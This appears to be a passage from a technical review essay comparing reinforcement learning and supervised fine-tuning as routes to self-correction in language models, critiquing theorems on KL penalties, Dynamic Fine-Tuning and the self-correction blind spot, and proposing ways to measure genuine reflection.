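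The factor of $L$ assumes that every token's probability changes by a similar amount. A decision whose probability rises from 1% to 50% has a log-ratio of 3.9, the same as the total for 100 answer tokens with log-ratios of 0.039 each. RL may also change only a few answer tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues recovered most of one RL model's gain by replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens.

The theorem also compares only immediate penalties, while the gradient depends on the whole Q-value. After a decision to resample, the model writes another long answer, and the penalty on that answer counts towards the decision's Q-value. By Zhao and colleagues' own derivation, the Q-value for resampling therefore grows with $L$ as well. Only the final decision to stop has no later penalties. Since every extra attempt adds to the total penalty, a penalty in the reward should discourage retries.

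These later penalties count only if the algorithm puts the penalty in the reward. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one algorithm that does, REINFORCE++, and Zhao and colleagues write that GRPO does too. However, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss, so each token gets only its own term, without the penalties from later tokens. The settings for the multiplication experiment also list a KL loss. The recursion in Theorem 3.2 therefore describes a different algorithm from the one that produced the results.

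When the KL penalty is included in the loss, its usual estimator acts roughly like SFT on text the current model writes, with the reference model as teacher. The penalty's pull on a token depends on how far that token's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, regardless of the answer's length.

Some evidence suggests that such a pull can keep a single decisive token from becoming more likely. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025), a small GPT-2 model learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and was then trained with RL on eight-digit ones. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. Under a standard KL penalty, the probability of the right token often fell back to its starting level. It stayed high under a modified penalty that was weaker wherever the original model was unsure. These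 tokens are steps in a calculation rather than decisions to stop or retry, but they are just as short.

Part of Theorem 3.2 still holds. If a model can earn the same reward by changing either one token or 200 tokens, each by the same amount, changing one incurs a smaller penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why a model fails when it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can earn that reward with the smallest penalty by changing the short final answer and leaving the reasoning alone. The penalty therefore favors changes to short pieces of text, but those changes can be for the worse.

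### The 7 × 8 example

Zhao and colleagues illustrate both theorems with a model that calculates 7 × 8. The model answers 56, which is right, or 54, which is wrong, and then stops or resamples. Three adjustable numbers, called logits, set its probabilities through the logistic function $\sigma$.

| Logit | What it controls | Current probability | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_s$ | Giving the right answer | 0.5987 | 0.5744 |
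| $\theta_{d,W}$ | Resampling after a wrong answer | 0.8022 | 0.7685 |
| $\theta_{d,C}$ | Stopping after a right answer | 0.9002 | 0.8808 |

In the example, the model answers 54, resamples, answers 56 and stops. This response gets an advantage of 0.5. The gradient of $\log \sigma(\theta)$ is $1 - \sigma(\theta)$, so the reward gradients for the two decisions are

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8022) = +0.0989 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times (1 - 0.9002) = +0.0499.$$

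The sampling logit comes in twice, once for the wrong answer and once for the right one:

$$0.5 \times (-0.5987 + 0.4013) = -0.0987.$$

To calculate the KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues treat each answer as eight tokens long and multiply its log-ratio by 8, then add the terms for all later steps. In the next table, a positive number favours the step and a negative number discourages it.

| Step | Its own KL term | With all later terms |
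|---|---|---|
| Answer 54 | +0.4704 | +0.0737 |
| Resample | −0.0429 | −0.3967 |
| Answer 56 | −0.3320 | −0.3538 |
| Stop | −0.0218 | −0.0218 |

Multiplying these totals by the gradients of the log-probabilities gives the KL gradient for each logit. The last column shows this gradient multiplied by the experiment's coefficient of 0.001, which the example leaves out.

| Logit | Reward gradient | KL gradient | Published sum | KL gradient × 0.001 |
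|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_s$, right answer | −0.0987 | −0.1861 | −0.2848 | −0.0002 |
| $\theta_{d,W}$, resample if wrong | +0.0989 | −0.0785 | +0.0204 | −0.0001 |
| $\theta_{d,C}$, stop if right | +0.0499 | −0.0022 | +0.0477 | −0.000002 |

With the coefficient included, the reward gradient is more than 500 times the KL gradient for every logit, which counts against Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty holds sampling steady while the reward improves the decisions. Putting the penalty in the loss, as the experiment did, would change the individual KL gradients but leave them just as negligible. The penalty grows as a model moves away from its reference, so it could matter more later in training, but at this weight the model would have to move a long way first. Shah and colleagues tried much larger coefficients, from 0.05 to 1, and found that Qwen2.5-7B did better with smaller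 ones.

Multiplying by 8 is also a mistake. The example defines 0.4013 as the probability of the whole wrong answer, so its log-ratio already covers all eight tokens. Without the extra factor, the KL gradients are about +0.003 for sampling, −0.021 for resampling and −0.002 for stopping. The penalty is then strongest on the decision to resample, which is the opposite of what the example is meant to show.

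Sampling isn't steady in the published calculations either. Its gradient is the largest of the three and is negative, so the update makes the right answer less likely. Even the reward gradient is negative, because this response contains a wrong answer as well as a right one and GRPO reinforces both. For a response of this form, the reward gradient on $\theta_s$ is $A(1 - 2p_s)$, which is negative whenever the model is right more than half the time. Only the other responses in the group can offset this.

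### Extending the argument to SFT

Theorem 3.2 is about a term in the RL objective, so a claim about SFT needs its own argument. Zhao and colleagues offer two, the first being that SFT resembles a KL penalty with no reward to counteract it. Minimising the SFT loss does minimise a KL divergence, but from the training examples to the model. The penalty pulls a model towards its old behaviour, including its old decisions, whereas SFT pulls it towards whatever decisions the examples contain. The rest of an SFT example is also fixed regardless of what the model would have chosen, so a decision doesn't accumulate later penalties.

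The second argument builds on work by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, who rewrite SFT as a policy gradient. The model samples a response $y$ and gets a reward only if it exactly matches the example $y^*$:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole response, and the reward $R(y)$ is $1/\pi_\theta(y)$ for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so the model gets a larger reward for matching a less likely example. Wu and colleagues blame this $1/\pi_\theta$ factor for unstable training and poor generalisation. Zhao and colleagues derive Q-values for SFT that add up $1/\pi_\theta$ over all later tokens. The value of a decision then depends on the probabilities of later answers, and the value of an answer depends on the probabilities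 of later decisions. They call this policy entanglement and conclude that SFT can't assign credit cleanly.

These Q-values don't follow from the SFT gradient. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the $1/\pi_\theta$ factor cancels. A model that gives an example a probability of 0.01 would sample it once in 100 attempts on average and earn a reward of 100, so the example's average weight is 1. The factor also cancels for single tokens. The SFT gradient on a token's own logit is $1 - q$, where $q$ is the token's probability, so it is larger for unlikely tokens but never exceeds 1.

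Zhao and colleagues' formula for the SFT gradient also gives every token a weight of one. Their Q-values contradict this most clearly at the final decision to stop, where the Q-value is zero. A weight of zero there would mean that SFT never trains a model to stop, but the examples include the stop and the loss covers it like any other token.

Wu and colleagues' version supports the opposite conclusion. It multiplies the gradient of the whole response by a single number, as GRPO does with its advantage, so by the reasoning of Theorem 3.1, SFT is balanced too. The reduction of GRPO to SFT in *S-GRPO* leads to the same conclusion.

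### What Dynamic Fine-Tuning does to a rare decision

Wu and colleagues' remedy is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. Zhao and colleagues argue that this removes the entanglement and so trains decisions better, though not perfectly. They cite DFT's results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 worked solutions.

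| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.68% | 40.12% | 21.25% |
| After SFT | 2.48% | 53.96% | 23.62% |
| After DFT | 8.56% | 68.20% | 37.15% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so these scores mean about 2.0, 0.7 and 2.6 problems solved on average. The gains across all five benchmarks are much larger but may have little to do with reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested the untrained model with a chat template. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it without one and got 69.0%, slightly above the model's MATH500 score after DFT. None of these results measures fixes or breaks.

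A short calculation shows why DFT is an unlikely way to teach revision. Suppose that the examples resample in a share $p$ of the situations that look alike to the model, and that the model resamples with probability $q$. The average push on the logit for resampling is

$$\text{SFT: } p - q, \qquad \text{DFT: } (2p - 1)\,q(1 - q).$$

SFT settles where $q = p$, so the model resamples as often as the examples do. DFT keeps pushing towards whichever choice is more common in the examples. If the examples resample in 30% of these situations, a model trained with DFT eventually never resamples. Even if the examples always resample, a model that starts at $q = 0.01$ gets a push of only 0.0099 from DFT, compared with 0.99 from SFT.

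*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the general version of this result, that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common token in the data. *PriFT* (2026) reports that models drift further from their starting point under DFT than under SFT, and that DFT suppresses unlikely tokens more. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also finds the drift, but reports that DFT is closer to RL in one respect, because its objective is a tighter lower bound on the RL objective. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method restores some of the weight that DFT takes from unlikely tokens, and it consistently beat both DFT and SFT in standard mathematics and code training. If DFT improves reasoning, it probably doesn't do so by improving decisions about when to revise.

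### Reflection in RL without a KL penalty

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty from RL and still report reflection. If the uneven penalty were what lets RL develop reflection, RL without it should develop less.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a zero-RL recipe that omits the penalty because a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point. The recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from near 0% to 50%. The developers saw almost no checking of earlier steps at the start of training, but clear reflection and backtracking later. In one trace, the model calculated that 54.75 residents of a town owned all four of certain items, wrote that the number had to be whole, and tried a different way of counting.

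That is a real check on an answer, but the evidence is two traces with no counts. DAPO also changed how GRPO limits its updates. With the usual limit, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. DAPO raised the upper limit so that the probability of rare tokens could increase more. A first "wait" is a rare token, so this change may have encouraged reflection regardless of the effect of removing the penalty.

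Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters without a KL penalty. They tracked the words "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" and "however" as markers of reflection. Around step 680, reward and response length both began to rise faster, and the researchers saw more pronounced reflection in outputs from after that point than in earlier ones. They also found that correct responses containing a marker were longer than average, but this is weak evidence because a longer response has more chances to contain any given word. Kou, Hou and colleagues later found that the released 32-billion-parameter model almost never used "wait".

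These runs suggest that reflection can develop without a KL penalty. They don't show whether the penalty makes reflection more or less effective, because neither group reports fix or break rates for otherwise identical runs with and without the penalty.

### How strongly the reward trains each part

What remains of the theory is the reward. One response says little about its overall effect, but the accuracy formula from the stop-or-resample model gives the average over all possible responses. If $a$ is the final accuracy, differentiating the formula with respect to the three logits gives

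$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_s} = a(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_{d,W}} = a(1-a)\,p_{d|W}, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_{d,C}} = a(1-a)\,(1 - p_{d|C}).$$

With the probabilities in the 7 × 8 example, final accuracy is 87% and the three gradients are +0.112, +0.090 and +0.011. On average, the reward therefore makes right answers more likely, even though the gradient from the single response was negative. The gradient is also larger for sampling than for either decision. If the model rejected only 1% of its wrong answers, the gradient towards rejecting more of them would be a hundredth of the gradient for sampling. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that RL improved a Llama model much more once the model already had habits such as backtracking.

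In a reflective example that ends on the right answer, a retry follows every wrong answer, so SFT pushes the rejection probability $p_{d|W}$ towards 1 with a force of $1 - p_{d|W}$. This force is greatest when the model rarely rejects an answer, which is when the force from the reward is weakest. In this simple model, SFT is therefore better than rewards for getting a language model to start rejecting its wrong answers.

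Gradient attribution also can't explain the pattern in the multiplication results. SFT on reflective traces matched RL on problems up to 3×5 and collapsed on larger ones, but gradient attribution depends on the training objective, not on how many digits the test problems have. The theory would need to explain why only the RL model's decisions carry over to unfamiliar lengths.

The two methods still differ in what they penalise. When an RL model stops on a wrong answer, GRPO can lower the probability of that response. SFT on traces that all end correctly has no such examples, so it never penalises the model for stopping too early on its own mistakes. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that RL has an advantage in a graph-search problem for a similar reason, which is that only RL trains on the model's own failed paths.

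## Other explanations: exploration, easier checking and learning from failures

If uneven gradients don't explain why RL tends to produce better revision than SFT, other mechanisms might. Researchers have proposed several: checking an answer is easier than finding one, RL penalizes failures, exploration is useful when the answer is uncertain, and SFT data lacks corrections. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

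### When checking is easier than solving

In Countdown, checking that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32 takes three operations, but finding that combination takes a search. Researchers call this difference a generation-verification gap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain a puzzle in preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked.

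Offline methods such as DPO train the language model directly on those preference pairs. Online methods first use the pairs to train a reward model, then train the language model on its own responses, ranked by the reward model's scores. Online methods usually perform better, even though the reward model contains no information beyond what is in the pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches should perform equally well if reward models and language models can represent the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. In their experiments on summarising text, online training still did better by 10 to 12 points, with the same starting model, preference data and optimiser.

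Their explanation is that good checkers are simpler than good writers. Every reward model $r$ has a matching best policy, which gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

If a simple $r$ fits the data, online training only has to search the policies that match some simple $r$. Offline training has to search all policies, so it needs more data to find a good one.

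If this explanation is right, the online advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing nearly as simple as checking, and the advantage shrank to about one point. They also scored summaries by how many words each one shared, in order, with a human-written reference. A checker for that score would have to memorise the references, and could then write them out. With this score, online training gave no improvement.

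The tests are well designed, but they involve summarization rather than revision. In RL for mathematics, a program usually compares the final answer with a known one, so there is no reward model to learn. Each comparison also supplies new information about the model's own response, so the original puzzle doesn't arise. The experiments do show that penalties for bad responses can't explain the difference between online and offline DPO, because both versions lower the probability of the worse response.

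### Copying solutions of very different lengths

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that checking is easier to learn. It compares a learner that sees $n$ correct traces with one that sees $n$ of the base model's own traces, each labelled with a reward. The model can write up to $H$ tokens and gets a reward of 1 for each token after it reaches the solution. For example, if $H$ is 10,000, reaching the solution after 2,000 tokens gives a reward of 8,000.

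Imitation suffers when correct traces vary a lot in length, because the learner has to copy slow, wandering solutions as well as quick ones. Rewards tell the other learner which traces are better. It can use that information if the base model has a reasonable chance of sampling a trace clearly better than its own average, a condition the paper calls anti-concentration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two learners fall short of the best available policy by

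$$\text{imitation: at least } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{rewards: at most } \frac{H}{n}.$$

The first is a worst-case bound for highly varied traces. If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 and 1. When $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the difference between the shortfalls grows as $\sqrt{H}$, but the maximum reward grows as $H$. The guaranteed advantage therefore shrinks as a share of the maximum reward, from 1% when $H$ and $n$ are 10,000 to 0.1% when they are a million.

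The same theory implies that SFT should do well when correct traces are alike. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues tested an SFT model trained on wrong solutions joined to a right one, much like Pair-SFT. They compared it with a method that sampled many separate solutions and used a trained verifier to choose one. SFT did better on the MATH problems with the least varied solutions, but worse over the whole benchmark. The verifier method used tokens about eight times as efficiently as SFT.

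That experiment supports using a verifier, but it provides little evidence about whether RL can teach reflection, because the verifier was a separate model that was also used at test time, and the model writing the solutions never learned to revise them.

### How penalties can lead to another check

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *e3* that RL acts directly on the decision to stop. When RL penalizes a wrong response, it also lowers the probability of the special token that ends the response. That probability shifts to other continuations, which may include "Wait".

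Suppose a model that has given a wrong answer then ends its response with probability 0.90, writes "Wait" with probability 0.06 or writes some other token with probability 0.04. Penalizing the end token lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − 0.90 and raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. With a step size of 5, the logits change by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, and the probabilities become 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07. "Wait" is now twice as likely, although training included no example of a successful check.

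The increase depends on the word's existing probability, so a word that starts with a probability near zero stays near zero. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that zero-RL rarely introduced "wait" into models that didn't already use it.

The effect of GRPO training on stopping depends on how well the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the rewards and penalties on stopping roughly cancel if the model's state looks the same after right and wrong answers. If the states differ, training can make the model stop after right answers and continue after wrong ones.

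Setlur, Yang and colleagues describe the benefit with what amounts to the stop-or-resample model with perfect judgement and a limit of $k$ attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is

$$P(\text{failure}) = p^k.$$

If each attempt fails with probability $p = 0.8$, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time. SFT mainly lowers $p$, while penalties can also raise the number of attempts, $k$. More attempts help only if the model can check its answers.

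They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, where the model is better at checking than solving, and on multiplication, where it rarely checks its work. On Countdown, traces grew longer and accuracy rose as they raised the token limit. On multiplication, accuracy levelled off, and allowing 16 times as many tokens at test time added at most two points. They then fine-tuned the model on multiplication traces full of checks and ran RL again. This time traces grew longer and extra tokens helped, so SFT had supplied the checking skill that RL then used.

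Zhao and colleagues' RL model, by contrast, rejected about half of its wrong products even though it had no SFT on reflective traces. It was trained from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gandhi and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen model already checked its work far more than Llama did. The gap between checking and solving evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

The most informative comparison is between ordinary GRPO and a version that learns only from right responses, without penalising wrong ones. It comes close to a direct test of penalties, which the earlier studies of training ingredients lacked. Without penalties, the number of checks levelled off on Countdown and fell on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy was lower, and the model's choice of next token became much less varied. Removing penalties had far less effect on multiplication.

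The length bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in GRPO probably isn't the cause, because Setlur, Yang and colleagues used a version of it that averages over tokens instead of within each response. But their count of checks is crude, because they split traces at blank lines, so a new paragraph can look like a new check. They also don't report fix or break rates. Penalties aren't essential either, since RISE improved revision without them.

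Penalties can also shorten traces. A response that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as a failure, so training then penalizes a long search instead of an early stop. When Setlur, Yang and colleagues trained on hard problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model learned to stop searching early. They got better results by starting with easy problems at that limit and moving to harder ones at 16,000, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8%.

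### Reflection as exploration under uncertainty

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that ordinary RL gives a model any reason to reflect. They prove that a policy that never reflects can be optimal for such training because it can memorise the answers. The same weakness led to the collapse of plain multi-turn RL.

In one demonstration, a model was trained with GRPO over several passes through the data, with a limit of 32 tokens per response. It stopped reasoning and wrote only answers. Its training accuracy still matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems.

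They propose to train the model as if it didn't know which answer was right, using Bayes-adaptive RL, in which an agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about its environment and updates it as evidence comes in. Take two hypotheses, that 17 × 24 is 398 and that it is 408, and suppose the model thinks them equally likely. If it commits to one, it is right half the time. Suppose instead that it tries 398 first and applies a check that gives the correct verdict 90% of the time. If the check rejects 398, the probability that 398 is right falls to

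$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1.$$

The model should then switch to 408. If it always follows the check, it is right 90% of the time. If the check were no better than a coin toss, the model's belief would stay at one half and reflection would not help.

The example also shows the main weakness of the argument. Ordinary RL with a reward for the final answer would give the committed model an average reward of 0.5 and the checking model 0.9, so it rewards reflection as long as the model is unsure of the answer. This incentive disappears only once the model has memorised the answers to its training problems, and the proof doesn't show how soon that happens.

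Zhang, Wang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than one that ignores its history. With 1,024 equally likely answers at the ends of a branching tree, their adaptive policy tries one after another until it finds the right one, while the policy without memory has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. But the adaptive policy may need 1,024 trips down the tree, and the proof counts only one trip for the policy without memory. If that policy also returned to the start after each failure and chose its branches at random, it would succeed within 1,024 trips about 63% of the time.

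Both policies in the proof also receive a reward when they reach the right answer, which a language model at test time doesn't. And a language model has memory, since its earlier attempts remain in its context. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. Without that reward at test time, a model trained this way still needs to judge its own progress.

Their algorithm, BARL, samples five responses to each problem and treats their answers, together with the true one, as hypotheses. It gives step $a_t$ the value

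$$\sum_i Q_i(s_t, a_t)\;\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_t)\prod_{t'<t} e^{-\beta\,|r_{t'} - r_i(s_{t'},a_{t'})|},$$

up to normalisation. Here $Q_i$ is the value of the step if answer $y_i$ were right, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_t)$ is the model's current belief in that answer, and the product shrinks when the rewards so far disagree with what $y_i$ would predict. These rewards measure how much each step raised the probability of the true answer. The formula favours steps towards answers that remain plausible and gives the model a reason to abandon those that the evidence has ruled out.

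The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The middle method uses the same reward for progress but drops the weighting over hypotheses.

| Starting model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

On the two Qwen models, the progress reward accounts for more than half of the gain over GRPO, and the Bayesian part adds 0.6 or 0.7 points. BARL needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO to reach a given accuracy. It also made the smaller Qwen model reflect less often than it had before training, so that model's gain didn't come from more reflection. None of these results includes fix or break rates.

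A toy experiment seems to show a larger effect. A small network had to write a given digit three times in a row. It was trained on 0 and 1 and tested on 2. With ordinary RL, the network memorised the two training solutions and failed the test, while with BARL it succeeded. But BARL also rewarded the network during training for trying sequences it hadn't yet written, including 222, the test solution.

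A simpler approach is to reward exploration directly. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, a Microsoft project by Ye, Pham and colleagues, describes a method called Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play (RLSP). It starts with SFT on demonstrations of reasoning, then runs RL with separate rewards for exploration and correct answers. The simplest exploration reward encourages more intermediate steps. Models trained with it backtracked, tried different ideas and verified their work, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 23% on MATH500.

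Rewarding steps encourages padding, which is why RLSP also rewards correctness. The two rewards together can still favour a long correct response over a short correct one, whereas BARL values a step by how it affects the candidate answers. Because RLSP starts with SFT on demonstrations, the model may have learned backtracking and verification from those examples, and the exploration reward may then have made them more frequent.

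### Errors a model corrects only in other people's work

Perhaps a model can already correct its mistakes and training has simply never led it to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own partly written response. In the simplest case, the text states that 1 + 1 is 3. If the model corrects the user but not itself, lack of knowledge can't be the reason. Tsui defines the blind spot as

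$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's response})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%. Across 14 open models that weren't trained as reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

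Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. Tsui traces the problem to SFT data. The median example contained no correction markers in five common datasets of ordinary responses, but 30 and 170 in two collections of reasoning traces. Light fine-tuning on 5,306 correction traces reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. This is strong evidence that RL isn't the only way to bring out self-correction, at least for planted errors.

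A blind spot explains only a small share of models' real failures. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as a user's mistakes. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have been unable to catch the rest wherever they appeared. The large figures for the blind spot come from errors that somebody else wrote.

The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to keep writing. It has to reply to a user's message that contains an error, but it can stop after an error at the end of its own response. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. If stopping is much of the problem, the penalties that Setlur, Yang and colleagues describe would act on it directly. As in Essential AI's tests, every case contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait"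 would lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

In July 2026 Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a mathematical account. They describe how a small error in the model's hidden state $h$ spreads from one token to the next by multiplying matrices of derivatives:

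$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the size of this product's largest eigenvalue. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because errors then persist.

The theory's first assumption misdescribes transformers, the networks behind current language models. It takes each token's hidden state to be the previous token's state plus an update, and cites transformers' residual connections as the reason. Those connections run from layer to layer at a single token, and information from earlier tokens arrives through attention. The proof also treats the model's own error as a disturbance to its hidden state and a user's error as text, but in Tsui's experiment both are text. Even if errors did die away, a state with no trace of an error wouldn't help the model find and correct it.

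A second theorem concerns words like "Wait". It holds that a marker triggers correction if its relative effect on the hidden state, $\kappa$, is larger than

$$\kappa^* = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The proof derives the opposite inequality, $\kappa < \kappa^*$, and then reverses it without a valid reason. The theory places the blind spot at $\rho \geq 1$, but the threshold is zero or negative there, so any marker that has an effect should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold imposes no real condition in that range. To explain why "Wait" works, they use $\rho = 0.95$, but their first theorem allows no blind spot at that value.

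The third theorem states that SFT can't teach self-correction, but it covers only SFT on examples without errors, so it doesn't apply to SFT on Tsui's correction traces. Petrova and Vejsiu report low blind-spot rates for two "RL" models, but one of them, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, learned through SFT on R1's traces. Its rate was 9.8%, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary Llama model. If the figures are right, SFT on reflective examples can greatly reduce the blind-spot rate.

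### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A good checker is easier to learn than a good writer | RL's advantage vanishes when checking is as hard as writing | Two tests on summaries agree |
| Correct solutions vary too much to copy | SFT wins when solutions are alike, even if checking is easy | Tests on MATH agree, but without RL |
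| Penalties make stopping on a wrong answer less likely | Checks stop increasing if RL ignores failures | Countdown and mathematics agree |
| Ordinary RL rewards memorised answers | Reflection fades as a model memorises its training problems | One run with a 32-token limit, which left no room to reflect |
| SFT data lack corrections | A small set of corrections brings out an existing ability | Holds for planted errors, much less for the models' own |
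| Errors grow in the hidden state | Blind spots appear only when $\rho \geq 1$ | The proofs don't hold up |

The penalty explanation for why RL and SFT differ has the most direct support, because its main experiment changes little besides the training signal.

An experiment could separate the effect of penalties from the effect of having too few corrections in SFT data. Researchers could fine-tune a model on correction traces, then train two copies with GRPO, letting only one learn from wrong responses. They could then compare how often each copy fixes and breaks its own answers. If the lack of corrections in SFT data is the main problem, the two copies should perform about equally well. If penalties matter for the decision to stop, the copy that learns from wrong responses should reject more of its wrong answers without abandoning more of its right ones.

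## How to tell working reflection from imitated phrases

To compare SFT with RL, researchers have to separate working reflection from text that only resembles it. A model can write "wait" for no reason, replace a wrong answer by luck, supply an answer that its first response left out, or recheck its work without affecting the outcome. Fix and break rates alone can't distinguish all these cases. Researchers have devised tests for each, but have mostly run them on models that differ in much more than whether they were trained with SFT or RL.

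### Markers after wrong steps and after right ones

If reflection markers respond to mistakes, they should appear more often after a wrong step than after a right one. Kou and colleagues prepared a series of correct steps for each problem and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. A marker after an error is a hit, and a marker after correct steps is a false alarm.

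For the word "wait", OLMo-3's 7-billion-parameter base model had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%. After zero-RL, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. Since both rose, the model might simply have started using the word more freely.

Signal detection theory can separate that possibility from a better response to errors. It assumes that every step gives the model some evidence of a mistake, with more evidence on average after a real one, and that the model writes the marker when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence after wrong steps and after right ones, in standard deviations:

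$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. For "wait" this gives

$$\text{before RL: } -0.073 - (-0.845) = 0.77, \qquad \text{after RL: } 0.634 - (-0.662) \approx 1.3.$$

So the marker became a better sign of an error. If RL had only lowered the threshold, a hit rate of 73.7% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 45%. If it had only raised sensitivity and left false alarms at 19.9%, the hit rate would have reached about 67%. The lower threshold accounts for the remaining few points of the hit rate and for the extra false alarms.

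Kou and colleagues suggest that the threshold is lower because GRPO reinforces whole responses, so a marker that often comes before a useful check becomes more likely everywhere, including after correct steps. The higher sensitivity could come from the same process, because a check after a real error is more likely to change the reward. They didn't test this.

They measure the threshold with the criterion, $c$, which is minus the average of the two $z$ values. A lower $c$ means the model writes markers more readily. The table includes their results for any reflection marker, which they also measured in models that had SFT and preference tuning before RL.

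| Model and training | Marker | $d'$ before → after RL | $c$ before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | "Wait" only | 0.77 → 1.29 | 0.46 → 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | Any | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B, RL after SFT | Any | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, RL after SFT | Any | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

RL changed much less in the models that had already been through SFT. At 7 billion parameters, the routes without and with SFT start from the same base model and end with similar sensitivity, 1.09 and 1.02. On the second route, SFT and preference tuning seem to have produced about half of the improvement before RL began, although the two series used different prompts and sampling settings.

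Even a marker that is sensitive to errors can appear mostly after correct work. If 5% of steps contain an error, then at the rates above only 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" follow an error. After zero-RL, the figure is 13%.

The test doesn't measure whether the model then corrects the error. It counts a hit when a model writes "wait", even if the model repeats the mistake, and a miss when a model fixes the mistake without comment. The test also uses only planted arithmetic errors, and Tsui's results suggest that models are much worse at catching their own mistakes than planted ones.

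### Answers that change only in form

A scoring program may mark a model's first answer wrong because it couldn't find that answer in the output. If it then marks the second answer right, this can look like a correction even if the model gave the same answer both times. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated such cases from real changes of answer.

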